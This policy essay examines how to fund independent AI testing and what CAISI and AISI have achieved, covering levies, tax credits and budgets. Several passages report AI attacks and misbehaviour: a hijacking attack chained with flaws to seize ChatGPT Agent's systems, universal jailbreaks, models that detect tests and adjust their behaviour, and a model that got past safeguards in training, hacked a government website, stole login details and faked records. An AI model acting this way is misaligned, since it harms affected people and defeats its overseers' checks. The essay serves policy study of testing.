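*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund, to which developers would pay 0.05% of their investment in general-purpose AI. A company that invests between $19 billion and $100 billion a year would pay about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the testers, who would have to move to a different developer after a set period.

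Five developers would contribute between $50 million and $250 million a year to Koivula and Tlaie's fund, several times CAISI's budget of about $10 million. But joining would be voluntary, so a developer that expects a harsh report could stay out, and a member could threaten to leave. Like the developers' pool in the earlier example, the fund would also not account for benefits to strangers. A law making the payments compulsory could solve these problems.

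A fee can also encourage safety if its size depends on risk. The American government once charged nuclear operators for its promise to cover part of their liability, but it set the fee in proportion to a plant's power output, so running the plant more carefully did not lower the fee. Trout wants AI developers to pay a fee for each large training run, based on regular surveys of experts. The experts would earn more for answers that proved more common than the other experts had predicted, which is meant to discourage guessing and dishonesty.

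Trout would spend the money on safety research, using a formula that rewards projects with many backers. If developers contribute *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on to a project, the project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + ...)².

A test that five developers backed with $1 million each would receive $25 million, including $20 million from the fees. A test that one developer backed with $5 million would receive no top-up. The formula directs money towards tests useful to many companies, though developers could cheat by agreeing to back one another's projects. Developers would also choose the projects, so the formula suits shared research better than a test that some of them would rather avoid.

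### Tax credits for safety work

Governments can also pay developers to do more safety work themselves. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the decades that followed. Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed what they spent it on. AI developers may need a similar incentive. OpenAI promised one of its safety teams 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but Arbel reports that the team got only 1% to 2%.

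In the worked example of mitigation spending, the developer that bears 20% of the loss spends $69 million without a credit. If a credit refunded half of its spending, that developer would spend $139 million, and taxpayers would pay $69 million for $69 million of extra mitigation. The developer that bears 5% would still spend nothing. To bring either developer up to the social optimum of $230 million, the credit would have to refund a share of its spending equal to the share of the loss that falls on other people, which is 80% for the first developer and 95% for the second. Taxpayers would then pay for most of the mitigation, while the developer would still choose the tests.

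Companies may also relabel ordinary research as safety work, since many techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful. Arbel thinks elaborate cheating would be irrational for a modest credit, and wants auditors to check companies' claims. But a modest credit may be too small to change companies' behavior much, and a large one would be more tempting to abuse. Credits are better suited to research inside the companies than to independent testing.

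### Who should pay

A natural objection to public funding is that companies earning billions of dollars from a risky product should pay to have it checked, as car owners and drug companies do. Supporters of public funding usually reply that testers are less independent when the company they test pays them. This is a good argument against letting developers hire their own testers, but a much weaker one against a compulsory fee that goes to a tester someone else has chosen.

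| Source of money | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Does it cover rare losses? | Does it cover spread losses? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General taxation | The public | The government | Yes, if officials make them a priority | Yes, if officials make them a priority |
| Compulsory fees | Developers, who may pass some of the cost to customers | A regulator or an independent body, if the law says so | Yes, and a fee based on risk also gives developers a reason to reduce it | Yes, since nobody has to sue |
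| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers that join | The fund | Only as far as members agree to pay | Poorly, because members gain little from protecting strangers |
| Insurance | Developers, through premiums | Usually the insurer | Only up to the limit of the policy | Poorly, because few victims can make a claim |

Compulsory fees can cover the same losses as general taxation and share the cost more fairly. It therefore seems right that the leading developers, rather than taxpayers, should pay for routine tests of their own systems. Taxpayers have a better reason to pay for tests of models whose developers are abroad and refuse to contribute, or for research into whether the tests work.

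Fees also require a law, which may be hard to pass. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of policy. The experts were doubtful about most of them, rating voluntary standards and incentives to disclose risks highest and mandatory audits among the least promising. They answered in early 2025, before the break-ins of 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois has since passed a law requiring large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. California also passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state approve independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to use one. Until laws like these take effect and bring in money, a government that wants independent tests will have to pay for them or rely on developers' goodwill.

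Even a compulsory fee can leave a tester dependent on a few companies. If one developer invested $100 billion a year and four others invested $25 billion each, a 0.05% levy would raise $100 million, half of it from the largest developer. That developer could then press for easier tests whenever the fee came up for renewal. A legislature could reduce that company's leverage by collecting the levy as an ordinary tax and setting the tester's budget separately. Developers would still pay, but the tester would then depend on politicians for its budget.

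## What government testers have done with their money

American and British taxpayers have funded AI testing for several years. In a few cases, a flaw that a developer fixed or a warning that a government issued can be traced to that funding, but it is much harder to tell how much harm the testing prevented.

### Two budgets

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts $5 million from a $10 million government loan spread over two years, for a 2026 total of about $15 million. The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its own funding at £66 million a year, or about $87 million. The loan explains why AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts AISI's funding at about eight times CAISI's,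 while Transformer puts it at almost six times.

| | CAISI (United States) | AISI (Britain) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular yearly funding | $10m | £66m (about $87m) |
| Extra money | $10m loan over two years | £120m, announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Testing so far | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by July 2026 |
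| Power to require a test or block a release | None | None |
| Publishes its assessments | Not since June 2026 | Yes |

AISI's funding also looks more secure. In July, Britain's science and technology department, DSIT (2026), published accounts that include £240 million for AISI, apparently for the four years to March 2030. That is £60 million a year. HM Treasury then promised another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not specify the period. If AISI spends it over the same four years, its budget will average £90 million a year. The government's website now lists AISI as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, rather than DSIT.

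Dividing funding by the number of tests doesn't show that CAISI is better value than AISI. CAISI's $30 million over three fiscal years works out at about $750,000 per evaluation, while two years of AISI's current funding would come to £4.4 million per model. But one model can go through several evaluations, and AISI's budget also pays for research on safeguards, free testing software and more than £15 million in grants.

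### A bill for $20 million and a sponsor who wants $100 million

H.R. 9363, a bill sponsored by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would only permit this spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. In late July, Obernolte told a hearing that CAISI would need about $100 million a year, and was still discussing the amount with the White House. In November, AP still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million.

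Neither figure seems to be based on an estimate of what the tests would achieve. Transformer reports that $20 million is the most that House rules allowed the committee to put in the bill. Obernolte proposed $100 million in an amendment but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, but slightly more of it and slightly better.

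The bill would also establish CAISI in law, which may matter as much as the money. An administration could now abolish CAISI or change its role without asking Congress. A legal basis would make jobs there more secure, and if CAISI expected to exist in 2032, it could plan to replace its tests as they become outdated.

### Flaws that developers had missed

CAISI's best-documented success came in July 2025 and involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and browses websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in the product. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker. Its team then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following somebody else's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time.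 It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

This is good evidence that a government tester can find something a capable developer has missed, but weaker evidence for testing before release, because CAISI attacked the version of ChatGPT Agent that customers were already using. It had early access to the product and used it to learn how the product worked.

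If the fix spared 500 users a loss of $20,000 each, about the average in the FBI's 2025 complaints, it would have saved them as much as CAISI's budget for a year. Nobody knows whether a criminal would have found the same combination.

Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. These lists are a rough measure of what each agency has found, because developers decide what to include and CAISI may have shared some findings only with other government agencies.

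Safeguards seem to have improved while AISI has been testing them. In December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's safety rules in general, had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI helps companies strengthen their safeguards, so it probably deserves some of the credit, but the companies had their own reasons to do the work. AISI's experts still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

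A jailbreak can remain useful for testing after a developer has fixed it. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing to make sure that they no longer worked. A jailbreak found by a government tester can therefore help protect several later models, and a calculation of benefits over a single year would miss this.

### A hard test and a late warning

The results from Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, show that a public tester can learn a lot for very little extra money. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. If every successful run had cost the median for its model, the two models' 23 successes would have cost about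 $6,700 in computing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the test also clearly separated one generation from the next.

Several features of the test made the break-ins easier than they would be in practice. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block, although the models still had no login details. Help Net Security lists other caveats, including that nobody was defending the network, that AISI had turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons, and that the software lacked the latest updates. But AISI thinks the models can do more than it observed, and it didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker.

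According to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI's researchers said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" hacking rating for both models. OpenAI had already said in August that it could not rule out this rating for GPT-6 Astra. AISI provided stronger evidence for what OpenAI already suspected, but published it three months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

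The timing was better for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the report still came about two weeks after the public launch, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. It is unclear whether AISI's results influenced those safeguards. A warning after release can still help defenders if criminals need time to get past the safeguards, but it wastes some of the early access that AISI has negotiated.

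The warning reached people who could act on it. The prime minister received the findings before making a public statement about keeping AI under human control. Britain's NCSC advised organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also told them to fix known weaknesses within hours and disconnect any system that doesn't need the internet. The NCSC's Peter Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of the advice was new. The value of the advice therefore depends on how many organisations that ignored it before will now follow it, and it is too early to know.

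### The decisions of June 2026

The American government's own testers have played little part in its strongest actions against AI models so far. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable. CAISI, which is part of that department, seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the technology's capabilities. Yet Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence, and that the outcome depended on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also played only a minor part in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

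This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and an official may have taken more notice of CAISI's tests than colleagues realised. But the account is plausible given how quickly the decision was made. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to respond. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy takes about ten times as long. In the same debate, a British minister said AISI had access to both models before release and had used it to identify risks. The US government therefore blocked the models while making little use of its own tests, and AISI, which had studied them in advance, could not block them.

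Better use of tests could have been valuable even if the restriction was justified at first. Suppose losing the two models cost their users $1 billion a month (an invented figure). A test that gave officials the confidence to lift the restriction three days sooner would then have been worth $100 million, ten times CAISI's yearly budget. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

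### No untested release to compare with

The record cannot show how many attacks public testing has prevented, or whether it has prevented any, because the same model cannot be released both with and without a government test. The ChatGPT Agent case comes closest to showing a benefit, since the flaws were new to OpenAI, but the harm avoided is still a guess. In the Zero Energy case OpenAI had already restricted the older model because of its own tests, and in April Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview before British ministers issued their warning.

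AISI has six to eight times as much money as CAISI and is credited with finding more flaws, but this doesn't show that a bigger budget would make CAISI equally productive. AISI also has close links to Britain's security agencies, fairly stable political support and permission to publish, any of which might explain the difference.

The published cases are probably a biased sample too. When a government finds a flaw and a company fixes it, both have reason to announce it. They have less reason to announce three weeks of testing that found nothing, and leaving out such results makes government testing look more productive than it is. Governments may also keep the most alarming findings secret, which would have the opposite effect.

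Some of the missing evidence would be cheap to collect. Before each government test, developers could give an independent third party a dated list of the flaws they already know about. Comparing that list with the testers' findings would show how often the testers find something the developers had not.

### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, told Congress in July that CAISI could use more resources, but that the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants talented people to join for limited "tours of duty". If each expert cost $400,000 a year including computing and support (another invented figure), 25 people would use up CAISI's entire regular budget.

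More money might not fix this quickly. The law caps how many "critical technical experts" CAISI can hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment as well. If Congress raised the budget tenfold but kept the cap and government pay scales, CAISI would have to spend much of the extra money on computing and contractors.

AISI shows that a government can recruit from the industry. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. CAISI has strong people too, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. But hiring from the companies under test creates problems. Staff on short tours may hope to return to those companies, which gives them a reason to test leniently. Officials may also distrust a hire because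 of a former employer. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he used to work.

### Access by invitation

CAISI has tested models under voluntary agreements since the Commerce Department gave it its current duties in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. Neither developers nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings. The agreements have also been politically sensitive. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the White House then had the announcement taken down while it finished an executive order.

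A company that volunteers for testing is more likely to explain how its system works than one that is required to take part, which may provide only what the law demands. Such an explanation helped CAISI test ChatGPT Agent. But the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer, so the models that governments test may be safer on average than the ones they don't.

A tester without powers also can't require a fix. Westminster Brief records a Commons exchange from May 2026 in which the MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. This is a fair criticism of the British system as a whole but perhaps less fair to AISI, which doesn't include sexual images in the examples it gives of its research and could not have blocked the model's release even if it had found the problem. For harm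 of this kind, a law against the images seems more useful than another test. The minister in the exchange pointed to new powers to apply rules on illegal content to chatbots that the rules had not covered.

### Results that stay inside the government

In June 2026, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the president's new executive order. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, CAISI kept testing models internally. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and AP found in November that they had not resumed.

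Keeping some results secret is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. AISI handles this by publishing how often models succeeded and roughly what they did. Halting publication completely does harm beyond the loss to customers. It removes the published results, the part of testing closest to a public good, and hides CAISI's performance from outsiders. Legislators choosing between $20 million and $100 million have no recent public assessments to help them judge what the money would buy.

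CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. AP later wrote that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then, Fall had resigned after a few months in charge of CAISI, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

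Critics told AP that the White House might alter or bury findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. CAISI had too little influence in June, and officials are more likely to act on warnings from a body they work closely with. But a warning about a politically favoured company might never be made public.

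AISI is also close to those in power. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the intelligence agency. Such closeness doesn't have to destroy a tester's credibility. An important safeguard is that outsiders can read AISI's findings and compare them with what ministers do. Outsiders can't currently make that comparison for CAISI, which has moved closer to the president's staff.

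### When a model thinks it is being tested

Money and independence won't help much if the tests give wrong results. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's account of how its models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to what the tester seems to want. More capable models detect inconsistent replies from simulated tools, made-up data and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. Newer models may recognise a test that earlier ones did not, which is another reason tests need replacing.

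A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November, compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the obvious fear, which is that models behave well only when they think someone is watching.

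The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. The study covered only six models, and its test cases matched real ones only approximately. Still, it shows that awareness of a test can produce false alarms as well as false reassurance, and a false alarm could delay a safe product for months.

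This is less of a problem for tests of ability when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into Zero Energy 12 times out of 12 can do it, whether or not it detects that it is being tested. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have performed below its ability. Public testers can therefore put more trust in a finding that a model is dangerous than in a finding that it isn't.

Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap only because they had records of real use. A government tester usually has no such records, so it can't tell how far off its own results are. Giving testers a sample of anonymised records might improve their work more than funding new tests would, provided the developer didn't choose the sample.

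### Harm before there is anything to release

A test shortly before release can't prevent harm that a model does during development. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that an OpenAI model got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. The break-ins during safety tests described earlier also happened inside developers' or testers' operations. So did the theft of login details and the faking of records that OpenAI's internal audits have since found.

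OpenAI now checks a model's behaviour before its own staff can use it, and monitors everything the model does in internal use. The government has no equivalent process. Under the June executive order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. If a company had used a model internally for four months before that release, the government would have had access for at most the last month, although the model could have done damage at any point in the four.

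Testing earlier versions would add little computing cost. In the earlier example, a test cost $1 million to build and $2,000 to run on each of thirty systems, for a total of $1.06 million. Running it at four points in each system's development would raise the total to $1.24 million. It would be harder to find enough staff to interpret 120 sets of results instead of 30, and developers willing to show a government their unfinished models.
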